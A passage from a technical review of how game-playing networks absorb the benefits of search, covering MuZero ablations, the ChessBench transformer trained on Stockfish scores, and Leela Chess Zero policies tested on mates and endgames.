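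At this rate, replacing 20,000 simulations in AlphaGo Zero would take about 4,500 times more training, or nearly 500 years at the pace of the 40-day run. This estimate is doubtful because Jones reported the exchange rate for only one board size in one game, with trees of at most 512 nodes. Jones also suggested that the smooth improvement might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes a similar relation between training and rating in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are also small games.

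Even in Hex, the rate at which training can replace search isn't constant. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated and extended Jones's experiment. Among weak agents, ten times more training could replace about forty times more search. Among strong ones, it took forty times more training to replace about thirteen times more search. Within 500 rating points of perfect play, the trade-off disappeared, and scaling up the networks was no longer enough to improve play without more search. A player 500 points below perfect play scores about 5% against a perfect player. If Go behaves similarly, no amount of the same kind of training would bring the raw network up to the level of the strongest searching programs.

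Using more training to make up for less search would also require a larger network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* notes that the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails with very little improvement, so continuing the same runs would have gained little. A larger network needs more computation per pass, which offsets part of the savings from searching less. However, better training methods can greatly reduce the training computation required. Jang credits KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, with cutting the computation needed to train a very strong Go player by a factor of 40.

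A later comparison of language models gives a similar rate. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) to match the score that larger models reached with 111,300 on difficult science questions, or about fourteen times as many. But this is a single benchmark score, and the extra tokens are text the model writes while working on the question, with no tree of simulated moves.

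### Search as a teacher and search as a player

The AlphaGo Zero tournament shows what search adds to a network already trained with search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines what search contributes during training, using MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own world model. MuZero uses search to produce the policy's labels, to choose actions during training (which determines the situations the network learns from), and to choose actions after training. The researchers switched these uses on and off separately. When they turned off search for the labels, the agent looked only one step ahead.

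They tested the variants on eight tasks: three video games (Ms. Pacman, its simplified version Minipacman, and Hero), three simulated bodies to control (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero. The three middle columns show the scores of agents that played without search after training, and the last column shows how much search during play added to the third agent's score.

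| Task | Search for labels only | Search for experience only | Search for both | Added by search during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
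| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 9.7 |

An agent that looked one step ahead for its labels and otherwise never searched had a median score of 46.7. Using search throughout training raised this to 90.3, and using it during play as well added the last 9.7 points. So in most of these tasks, the network kept nearly all the benefit of search. Small differences mean little because repeated runs varied widely. In Hero, the agent without search during play scored anywhere from 14,059 to 37,245 game points. These agents also sampled their actions from the policy, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network always took the top choice, and sampling may have lowered their scores.

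Go was one of the two exceptions. MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, when it played with search, and 40% when it played without. The drop was smaller in Sokoban, from 97% of puzzles solved to 85%. In Sokoban, search mattered mostly for producing the training labels. Agents that used search to gather experience but looked only one step ahead to compute their labels solved no puzzles.

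Search can be valuable during training even when it adds little during play, as results on the Atari game Ms. Pacman show. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They also replaced its training method with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without search. The new agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The lack of search during play can't explain most of this difference, since MuZero kept 92.5% of its Ms. Pacman score without search in tests by Hamrick and colleagues. Across the 57 Atari games that Schrittwieser and colleagues tested, more search during play helped slightly, up to about 100 simulations. They concluded that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". In Go, by contrast, MuZero played better with longer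 searches, up to ten seconds, which is about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training.

Acrobot is closer to the reverse case. The task is to swing a double pendulum upright and balance it, with a reward only for succeeding. Once the agent was using search to gather experience, better labels added 5 points, while search during play added 67. The first AlphaGo is a cleaner example. Its policy network learned from human games and its value network from games between policy networks, so neither was trained on the results of tree search. Search during play still made the program 1,373 Elo points stronger than the policy network alone.

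Hamrick and colleagues found that in most tasks, limiting the depth of the search tree during training made little difference to the resulting policy. Deeper trees did help in Go and Sokoban, but even there, searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable play. A policy can therefore learn to play well over long games from labels produced by short searches, because the value estimates at the end of each search carry information from later in the game.

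During play, search also depends on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every action in turn. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each of the five actions once and takes the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy with no search. The researchers think this is because the value estimates are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. A player that runs a value network once for every legal move could have the same problem, unless its training also covers bad moves.

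Search also did little to make up for gaps in training. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped only very slightly. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on the fewest mazes, but even then, scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze.

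## ChessBench: copying Stockfish's judgements into a transformer

One way to ensure that training covers bad moves is to have a strong engine score every legal move in every position. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, most of them between people of widely varying strength, and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16, the strongest publicly available engine at the time, spent 50 milliseconds searching each legal move in each position. The researchers trained networks to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores. A revised version of the paper, retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, released the data as a benchmark called ChessBench.

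The experiment isolates distillation better than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero's teacher changes whenever its network improves, whereas Stockfish is a fixed program that does not depend on the network being trained. Stockfish can also play in the same tournament as the network, and the difference in their ratings shows how much playing strength was lost in copying. Stockfish did all its searching before training began, which would have taken about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years, on a single processor.

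The networks were transformers, the architecture used in language models, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Their input was a 77-character string giving the contents of every square, the side to move, the remaining castling rights and a few other details. It contained almost nothing about earlier positions in the game, which later caused problems.

### Three targets, three ways to choose a move

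Stockfish reports its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to winning chances with a formula that Lichess uses:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn converts to a win percentage of 59%, and an advantage of five pawns, about a rook, to 86%. The researchers then divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin.

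The researchers compared three training targets, which can be illustrated with the six-stone game. An *action-value* network receives a position and a move. It should output a winning chance of 100% for "six stones, take two" and 0% for taking one or three. The program runs the network once for each move and plays the one with the highest value. A *state-value* network receives only a position. The program works out that the possible moves leave five, four or three stones, runs the network on each pile, and chooses the one that is worst for the opponent, which is four. A *best-move* network is an ordinary policy trained to predict the teacher's top move, an approach called behavioural cloning. The program plays the move that the network rates most probable.

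The main 270M model predicts action values. In a typical chess position it runs about 30 times, and ordinary code outside the network compares the results. Whether that counts as search depends partly on the definition. Ruoss and colleagues concede that the state-value policy might count as one-step search, because it needs the rules of chess to produce the next positions, and they claim to play "without search" only for the action-value and best-move policies. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, classify both value-based policies as search of depth one. The action-value policy has no external world model, so the network itself has to account for what each move does to the board, but it still relies on a selection step that programmers wrote. The best-move policy's only selection step is reading off the network's largest output.

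### What the copy lost

The researchers ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero and a network from Leela Chess Zero, each in three versions: the policy alone, the value estimate alone (applied to every legal move), and the full program with 400 simulations per move. They set the rating scale by giving the 270M model 2,299, its rating in Lichess games against other programs. The last column again comes from the Elo formula.

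| Player | How it chooses a move | Elo | 270M model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | tree search | 2,858 | 4% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | tree search on each legal move | 2,711 | 8.5% |
| AlphaZero | tree search | 2,470 | 27% |
| Leela's value estimate | one pass per legal move | 2,418 | 34% |
| ChessBench 270M model | one pass per legal move | 2,299 | – |
| Leela's policy | one pass | 2,292 | 51% |
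| AlphaZero's value estimate | one pass per legal move | 1,992 | 85% |
| AlphaZero's policy | one pass | 1,777 | 95% |

The copy finished 412 points below its teacher, though it would still score about one point in four against AlphaZero with search.

The model and Stockfish look closer on puzzles. On 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a player has to find every move of the solution, the model solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%, so the model failed about 460 and Stockfish about 20. A chess game contains many decisions, and one such failure can be enough to lose it, so a difference of a few percentage points on puzzles is compatible with a large gap in rating.

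Searching with 400 simulations added 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. These gains are much smaller than the 2,130 points in the AlphaGo Zero tournament, but AlphaGo Zero used roughly fifty times as many simulations, and the ratings come from different pools. Trying each legal move once and choosing the one with the best value, instead of following the policy, added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, which is between a fifth and a third of the gain from the full search.

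The 270M model wasn't especially fast either, even though it played without a search tree. In the researchers' timings, it took an average of 57 milliseconds per move, while Stockfish took about 1,500 because it spent 50 on every legal move. Leela with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds, about twice as long as the 270M model, and was 559 Elo points stronger. Leela's policy network alone took 4 milliseconds and was about as strong as the 270M model.

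### Why the network can't be reciting positions

Fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training data. Even if the network had memorized and solved all of these, they would account for at most two points of its 95.4% score, and the rest would have to come from positions it never saw. The network would also have had trouble storing the training set, which contains about 57 labels for every parameter in the largest model.

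Overlap was higher in a test set of ordinary games, at 14.7%, mostly because people often play the same openings. Removing duplicates from the training data limited the effect of this overlap, since common opening positions then appeared only a handful of times. Removing duplicates was also important for learning. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9M model on positions in their natural proportions, with popular openings repeated often, its puzzle accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 49.9%.

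All this rules out memorizing positions, but not storing patterns. The overlap count includes only identical positions, and a checkmate on the back row works the same way if a pawn on the far side of the board stands one square further up. A network that had learned many such patterns, and some way of combining them, could solve new puzzles without looking ahead. The low overlap is therefore good evidence of generalization, at least within ordinary chess, but we can learn little from it about whether the network calculates.

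### What improved the copy

The researchers varied one choice at a time, using 9M models and usually the positions from one million games. One experiment changed the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant. A transformer applies its layers one after another, so each layer could carry out one more step of a search-like computation. In the first version of the paper, puzzle accuracy rose from 62.3% with two layers to 81.3% with eight, and sixteen layers brought no further gain. In the revised version, performance levelled off at around sixteen layers. The improvement with depth is only weak evidence for lookahead, because depth would help any computation that takes several steps, such as working out which pieces attack which squares and then which of them have defenders. The plateau doesn't count strongly against lookahead either, because adding layers without adding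 parameters makes each layer narrower.

Giving the teacher more time made surprisingly little difference. When Stockfish searched each move for 50, 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds, the students trained on its labels solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles. A larger network might benefit from better labels, but at this scale the student's capacity limited its performance.

The choice of target mattered a good deal. Ruoss and colleagues had the three kinds of policy play each other, and set the best-move policy to zero in each comparison:

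| Target | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | +492 | +252 |
| State value | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

Each position provides one state value and one best move, but about 29 action values. The action-value network therefore had far more labels than the others when they all learned from the same games. Once the researchers gave every network 40 million labels, the action-value network lost its advantage over the state-value network, and its lead over the network trained to imitate best moves fell by about half.

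The amount of data doesn't explain the other 250 or so points of the gap. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move label contains too little information, since it records which move scored highest but discards the scores. They expect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not try it. Other results give some reason to doubt their prediction. AlphaZero's and Leela's policies learned from full distributions, in the form of visit shares, yet both play worse than policies that choose moves using the same networks' value estimates. In Hex, training on visit shares instead of single moves added only about 50 points. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the value-based policies use about 30 network evaluations to choose each move, while the best-move policy uses one.

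The ranking of the targets changes with scale. Ye and colleagues trained 7M-parameter models on the positions from 10,000 games and from 100,000 games. Action values came first both times, but best-move imitation beat state values, by 47 Elo points with the smaller dataset and by 389 with the larger. They then combined their best-move and state-value networks in an AlphaZero-style search with 100 simulations per move. With the larger dataset, the search added only two Elo points to the best-move policy's 1,467, presumably because the state-value network was weak.

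Larger models copied Stockfish better. In a later tournament, reported in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the 9M, 136M and 270M models scored 2,044, 2,257 and 2,299, a gain of roughly 40 to 55 points for each doubling in size. If the trend continued, closing a gap of 412 points would take eight to ten more doublings, or a network with between 70 and 280 billion parameters. That estimate is very uncertain because it extends a line far beyond three points, each with an error of about 40. Ruoss and colleagues say their experiments suggest the gap could eventually close, but that they can't claim it will.

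### Blunders, repetitions and wandering

Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least National Master strength, a level below grandmaster, to review the model's games. Most of its losses to other engines resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game the model took a pawn on the edge of the board with its bishop, allowing a reply that almost any search would have found. The opponent pushed another pawn, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a path for the queen to capture it.

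In another game the model gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, contrary to Stockfish's evaluation. One move later, the model's evaluation had changed to match Stockfish's. The network could evaluate the sacrifice correctly, but only from a position two half-moves later. A shallow search using the same network as its evaluator could have found the corrected score before the model played the sacrifice.

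The network also can't recognize when a position has been repeated, because its input doesn't include earlier positions. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, so the network may draw a game it is winning easily by moving back and forth. Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, points out that no learner could acquire the rule from this input. AlphaZero's network avoids the problem because it receives the history of the game. As a workaround, the ChessBench researchers had the program check whether a move would complete a repetition and, if so, set that move's value to 50%. The model still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

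The second weakness comes from the labels. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but the researchers recorded every such score as a 100% winning chance. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore get the same label, and the top bin also includes any advantage above about thirteen pawns. In a game against a person rated 2,145, the 9M model could have forced mate in three with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that forced mate in five. The slower mate still wins if the model carries it out, but the model chooses each move afresh, with no record of its earlier plan, so it can switch between winning plans without finishing any. Every extra move is also another chance to blunder. A search that reaches the checkmate can count the moves to it and choose the shorter line.

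The researchers patched this with Stockfish. When the model gives its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, Stockfish checks that assessment, and if it is confirmed, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. Goldberg objects that the resulting program does use search, contrary to the paper's main claim. That is true of the program that played on Lichess. Stockfish doesn't help the network reach an overwhelming position, but converting such a position into a win is part of playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues give no rating without the patch, so its effect on the rating is unknown. The puzzle results are better evidence about the network itself, because the patch was a workaround for playing full games.

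### Grandmaster level, against whom?

The paper's best-known number is a Lichess rating of 2,895, which the 270M model reached in 174 blitz games against people. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the entire game. The same model was rated 2,299 in 228 games played nearly all against other programs.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference of almost 600 points. People tend to resign when they are clearly lost, while many programs play on, which gives the model time to let a won game end in a draw. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so they form nearly separate rating pools. Finally, programs punish tactical mistakes that people miss. All three explanations are plausible, and the blunders the masters found fit the third well.

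Arjun Panickssery (2024) questioned the higher rating in *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2,500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and Panickssery guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for equally skilled players. The people who choose to challenge a program may also not be typical players. One of the researchers replied that the model had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only two of 365 games against people, and Panickssery withdrew the objection. In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) guessed that 2,895 on Lichess might correspond to about 2,500 in tournament play, but he suspected from the published games that the opponents weren't very strong.

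Blitz also suits the network, because a person calculates much further with two hours than with three minutes, while the network gives the same answer however long it has. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, partly because none of these networks has faced people at classical time controls. "Grandmaster level in online blitz" seems about right. The 2,895 rating is of little use for measuring distillation, though, because it compares the network with people rather than with Stockfish, which the network was copying.

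### Leela had already done it

The first version of the paper described the model as, to its authors' knowledge, the strongest chess engine without explicit search. That version compared the model with AlphaZero's networks but not with Leela's, and followers of computer chess noticed the omission at once. Sadler had been practising for years against Leela with its search limited to a single position. In a 101-game match for an earlier book, he scored 78% against it, and he estimated its strength at 2,450 to 2,550.

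In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), Leela Chess Zero's developers tested their networks on 1,000 difficult puzzles, with one pass per legal move as in the DeepMind study. Their latest networks solved a higher percentage than the 270M model had, and the newest one did so with its policy alone. The comparison is a little loose because the developers took DeepMind's percentages from the published paper instead of running the 270M model on their own puzzles. But Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, later used DeepMind's puzzle set and found that a newer network of Leela's type matched the 270M model with about a thirtieth of the computation per move.

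In response, Ruoss and colleagues added Leela to the tournament, and the results support the critics. Leela's policy matched their model using a single pass, where the model needed about 30 passes, and Leela's value estimate beat the model by 119 points. They replied that they had set out to learn whether an ordinary transformer could approximate a complex search algorithm, and had not tried everything that might make it play better. That is reasonable, although the original title made the paper sound like a claim about playing strength.

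The objection is more about who deserves the credit than about what distillation can do. Leela's network is also a distilled policy, trained to predict the share of visits a tree search gives each move. It is the stricter test of the two because its policy reached 2,292 without a selection step and without using Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues describe T82, the Leela network they used, as convolutional, apparently by mistake. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, the list they took it from, gives its size as 768 filters and 15 blocks. Those dimensions match the 15-layer transformer that Jenner and colleagues later examined for signs of lookahead, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also identifies that transformer as T82. So the tournament compared two transformers that had learned from different searches.

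## Leela Chess Zero without search: accuracy falls as the winning line gets longer

The strongest network now playing chess without search also comes from the Leela project, and Monroe and colleagues described it in May 2026. They trained a transformer with 191 million parameters on games that an earlier Leela transformer, with 100 million parameters, had played against itself using 600 search nodes per move. The new network was trained to predict each move's share of the search visits and the game's result. The games were a fixed dataset, so this was a single round of distillation.

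Their tournament included the ChessBench models and set the scale by giving the largest one its earlier rating of 2,299.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela network, value estimate | one pass per legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| New Leela network, policy | one pass | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| ChessBench 270M model | one pass per legal move | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |
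| Older Leela network, value estimate | one pass per legal move | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Older Leela network, policy | one pass | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

The new policy was rated 75 points above the ChessBench model and used about a 56th of the computation, though each rating has an error of nearly 40 points. Much of its improvement over the older Leela network, which is convolutional, must come from the design, because the older network has slightly more parameters. The new network represents each of the 64 squares separately. For every position, it computes how strongly each square should draw on information from each other square, so it can connect squares a rook's move apart as easily as neighbours.

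A better policy also improves play with search. Monroe and colleagues put the old and new networks into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games between the two versions at each of three time limits. The new network added 105 to 112 Elo points. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months of development between versions 16 and 17. Leela engines with networks of the new type also won three online tournaments that included Stockfish. Without search, the new network added 278 points, so search seems to make up for more than half of the older network's disadvantage. This fraction is rough because the two figures come from different sets of opponents and openings.

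None of this closes the gap between playing with search and playing without it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for a small self-play system using its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search still added 137 points. Monroe and colleagues don't give the equivalent figure for the 191-million-parameter network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a rating of 3,444 for the full Leela engine, but from a different rating pool. Even the order of the ChessBench models depends on the rating scale. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the 270M model at 2,505 and the 136M model at 2,584, which reverses their order in the tournament above.

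### Mates in one to five

High puzzle scores can overstate the policy's ability because most puzzles are short. In a set of 100,000 that Miłosz and colleagues took from Lichess, the solver has to find 2.3 moves on average, and the new Leela policy solved 93.9%. They also sorted forced checkmates by length. In a "mate in three", the player to move can give checkmate on their third move whatever the opponent does. They counted a mate as solved only if the policy's top choice kept the forced mate at every step.

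| Forced mate in | Puzzles solved | Implied success on the first move | Chance of sampling the whole line | The same, per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% | 62% | 85% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% | 34% | 77% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% | 16% | 69% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a longer line has more moves to get wrong. To see whether that is enough, suppose that the right first move in a mate in five leads to an ordinary mate in four. Then

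share of mates in N solved = success on the first move × share of mates in N − 1 solved

and dividing each figure in the second column by the one above it gives the third. If errors merely accumulated, the success rate on the first move would stay at about 99%, and the policy would solve about 96% of mates in five. It solved 58%. The first move of a long mate is itself harder for the network to find than the first move of a short one.

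The division is only a rough guide because the puzzle sets differ. The sets for mates in one to four are samples of 20,000 puzzles each from another group's collection, while the set for mates in five contains all 4,465 Lichess puzzles with a mate of exactly that length. The position after the first move of a mate in five may also be harder or easier than a typical mate in four.

The last two columns avoid this comparison between sets. Miłosz and colleagues calculated the chance that the policy would produce the entire winning line if it sampled moves from its own probabilities. The figures are geometric means, so a few puzzles with almost no chance lower them a lot. Taking the fifth root of the figure for mates in five gives an average of 69% per move, against 92% for mates in one. That 69% includes the final moves of each line, which are short mates and presumably easy, so the early moves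 must average below 69%.

A search that tries every legal move always finds a mate in one, after about 30 attempts. The Leela policy usually finds it, but not always. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows a position in which White can give checkmate at once with the queen. The policy gives that move a probability of 28.8%, and gives a pawn capture 35.8%.

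### Long lines or rare positions?

Accuracy may fall because a mate in five takes more calculation than fits into one pass through the network, but it may also fall because the network saw fewer long mates in training. Longer mates are probably rarer in the training data. Every game in which a player carries out a mate in five also contains a mate in four, three, two and one, so in games played to the end, short mates must be at least as common as long ones.

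*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, compared Leela's choices with *tablebases*, which list the result of every move in positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Chess is solved for these positions, so each move could be checked against the right answer, which studies of ordinary positions lack. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Leela has since replaced the networks tested, so the error rates are out of date.

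| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The five-piece column covers a random sample that Haque took from a single endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). For the other endgames tested, the columns cover every position where the choice of move could change the result.

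Haque grouped positions by the length of the forced win or, in drawn positions, of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. The policy's mistakes were tied more to rarity than to length, with the highest error rates in groups that contained few positions, even when the lines were short. With search, mistakes were tied more to length. In four-piece endgames, a search of 400 simulations made mistakes only when the lines were long, even when the policy did badly on short ones.

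This doesn't settle the question, because Haque counted how many positions of each kind exist but left their frequency in Leela's training games for future work. Also, a single move that preserves a win can be easy to find even if the win is very long. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, which takes 131 half-moves, the policy's top choice was one of two winning moves. A mate puzzle, by contrast, usually has one right answer at every step. The results on mates in one to five are therefore good evidence that the policy gets worse on longer forced lines, but they don't show whether the cause is a limit on calculation or a shortage of training examples.

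The endgame results also show that training can substitute for search. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in a conference paper with the same title, tested an early snapshot of the network alongside the strong one. In four-piece endgames, the early policy blundered in 10% of positions without search and in 0.8% with 400 simulations. According to the thesis, 1,600 simulations reduced this to 0.4%. The strong policy blundered in 0.23% of positions without search.

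The strong policy's error rate rose about 25-fold from three pieces to four, and another eightfold in the five-piece endgame. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested a later version of Leela on a different selection of endgames with three to five pieces. Its policy made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. Even with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, where White's advantage is overwhelming, it failed to keep the win in 1.1% of winning positions. In the four endgames they chose for a follow-up, a search of up to 400 nodes removed most of the mistakes.

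Search occasionally made the choice of move worse. In one pawn endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, the policy ranked the winning pawn move first, at 35.6%, just ahead of a king move that only draws, at 34.8%. The value estimates were higher for the king move, so the search chose it. The search switched to the winning move only after about 2,700 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluated as won. In a five-piece example from the thesis, the search picked a winning move for its first 36 simulations and a drawing one for roughly the next 80,000. Leela used 800 simulations per move when generating its training games, so if the pawn endgame had come up in one of them, a search like this one would have produced a training label worse than the policy's first choice.

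### Labels from a player that searches

Even a search that gets the position right may produce the wrong training label for a network that will play without search. Miłosz and colleagues describe two mismatches between how Leela's policy learns and how it plays on its own.

One problem is the training target. The policy learns to match the share of search visits each move received, but the best move for a player that searches isn't always the best for one that doesn't. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but only if the player then finds three exact moves, and any mistake loses the game. A quiet alternative scores 70% on average. The search finds the three moves, so it gives the sacrifice nearly all its visits, and the policy is trained to play it. But a policy that finds each of the three moves 80% of the time will win only 0.8³, or 51%, of the games in which it plays the sacrifice, so it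 would do better with the quiet move.

Visit shares are noisy too, because some visits go to moves that the search explores and then rejects. The mismatch can also make the network less likely to play the sacrifice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that a related Leela network often favours a winning move in its middle layers, then switches to a safer one in the final layer.

The other mismatch is in the positions, because both sides searched in the training games and the data therefore consist of positions that strong players reach. A policy playing without search makes mistakes that search would have avoided. Each mistake leads to positions that the training data cover less well, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers in imitation learning call this *covariate shift*. A self-driving car trained on recordings of good drivers has the same problem when it drifts out of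 its lane, because the recordings contain few examples of getting back.

More rounds of ordinary AlphaZero training wouldn't remove either mismatch. The search improves each round, but it still chooses the moves and produces the labels.

### Repair by self-play without search

The obvious remedy is to let the policy play by itself and learn from what happens. Miłosz and colleagues started from the finished Leela network and ran 1,024 games in parallel, with the policy sampling its moves from a single pass. After each move, they compared the network's value estimates before and after:

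advantage = (1 − v(next position)) − v(current position)

Here v is the expected score of the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The formula subtracts from 1 because the opponent moves next. A positive advantage means the move turned out better than the network expected. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The run lasted 2,000 updates, or about two million positions.

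This is a policy gradient, so, as in Hex, the network learns only from moves it happens to play, and a good move whose probability drops to almost nothing never comes back. To prevent this, Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original policy,

penalty = Σ p₀(a) · log(p₀(a) / p(a))

where p₀ is the original probability of move a and p the new one. If p approaches zero for a move that the original policy considered promising, the penalty grows without limit.

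Without any penalty, the policy from the starting position collapsed onto one sequence of four half-moves, which took up 99.9% of its probability. In the original policy, about 22,000 sequences accounted for 95%. The chance of sampling a complete mating line rose from 92% to 99% for mates in one but fell from 16% to 1% for mates in five.

With the penalty, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength barely changed, with the best version gaining 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points and scoring 52% in 1,000 games against the original. That gain is probably too high an estimate, because it is the largest among many configurations and the researchers ran each only once.

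The failures show why the repair achieved so little. The original policy chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. Miłosz and colleagues sorted these positions by the probability the original policy had given the right move, and counted how many the new policy got right.

| Original probability of the right move | Failed positions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 390 | none |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
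| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Over 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

In 71% of the failures, the policy ranked the right move second. Self-play moved some of these moves into first place, but it didn't recover any solution to which the policy had given almost no probability.

The table also helps explain why search adds so much to this network. Distillation preserved the search's candidate moves much better than its final choice. In about 94% of its failures, the policy still gave the right move a probability of at least 5%, enough for a search guided by the policy to consider it.

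The network often already had the information it needed to choose the right move. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. The value estimate for the position after the sacrifice was 100%, and no alternative came above 62%, yet the policy ranked the sacrifice third. A program that ran the network once for every legal move and chose the highest value would have played it. The self-play training used the same value estimates, one move ahead, so it probably worked in part by transferring information from the value output into the policy. It didn't transfer much, since self-play gained less than a fifth of the 92 Elo points that the network gains by choosing moves by value instead of by policy.

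### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions, for the same 2,000 updates, after removing all the test puzzles from the training set. It did far better on puzzles than any version trained by self-play. Its overall accuracy rose to 96.8%, and its accuracy on puzzles rated 2,400 or higher rose from 60% to 68%. But it was about 258 Elo points weaker at playing chess than the network it started from. In 1,000 games against that network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

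They blame the second mismatch, since the copy had trained on a fixed collection of positions and not on the ones its own play leads to. There may also be a simpler reason. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, and nearly all puzzles reward checks, captures and sacrifices. A network can therefore improve its score by favouring forcing moves, without calculating any further ahead. Most positions in a game have no winning tactic, and a player who sacrifices a piece anyway just loses it. The experiment didn't test this second explanation, but either explanation would make the puzzle score a poor guide to playing strength.

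In less extreme cases, too, a higher puzzle score did not mean stronger play. The ChessBench 270M model solved slightly more puzzles than the new Leela policy but finished 75 points below it. Among the self-play runs, the version with the highest puzzle score gained no playing strength. It had a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves instead of the penalty. When Miłosz and colleagues increased the bonus much further, the policy still solved 83% of the puzzles in a standard set of 10,000 but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

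This matters for lookahead because much of the research on these networks uses puzzles. As with ChessBench, a high puzzle score doesn't show that the network calculates, and a few thousand updates on similar puzzles can raise the score by three points. Sorting mates by length is a better test, because the kind of win stays the same while the amount of calculation grows. But a network that had stored enough mating patterns could also become less accurate as mates get longer, if it had stored fewer of the long ones.

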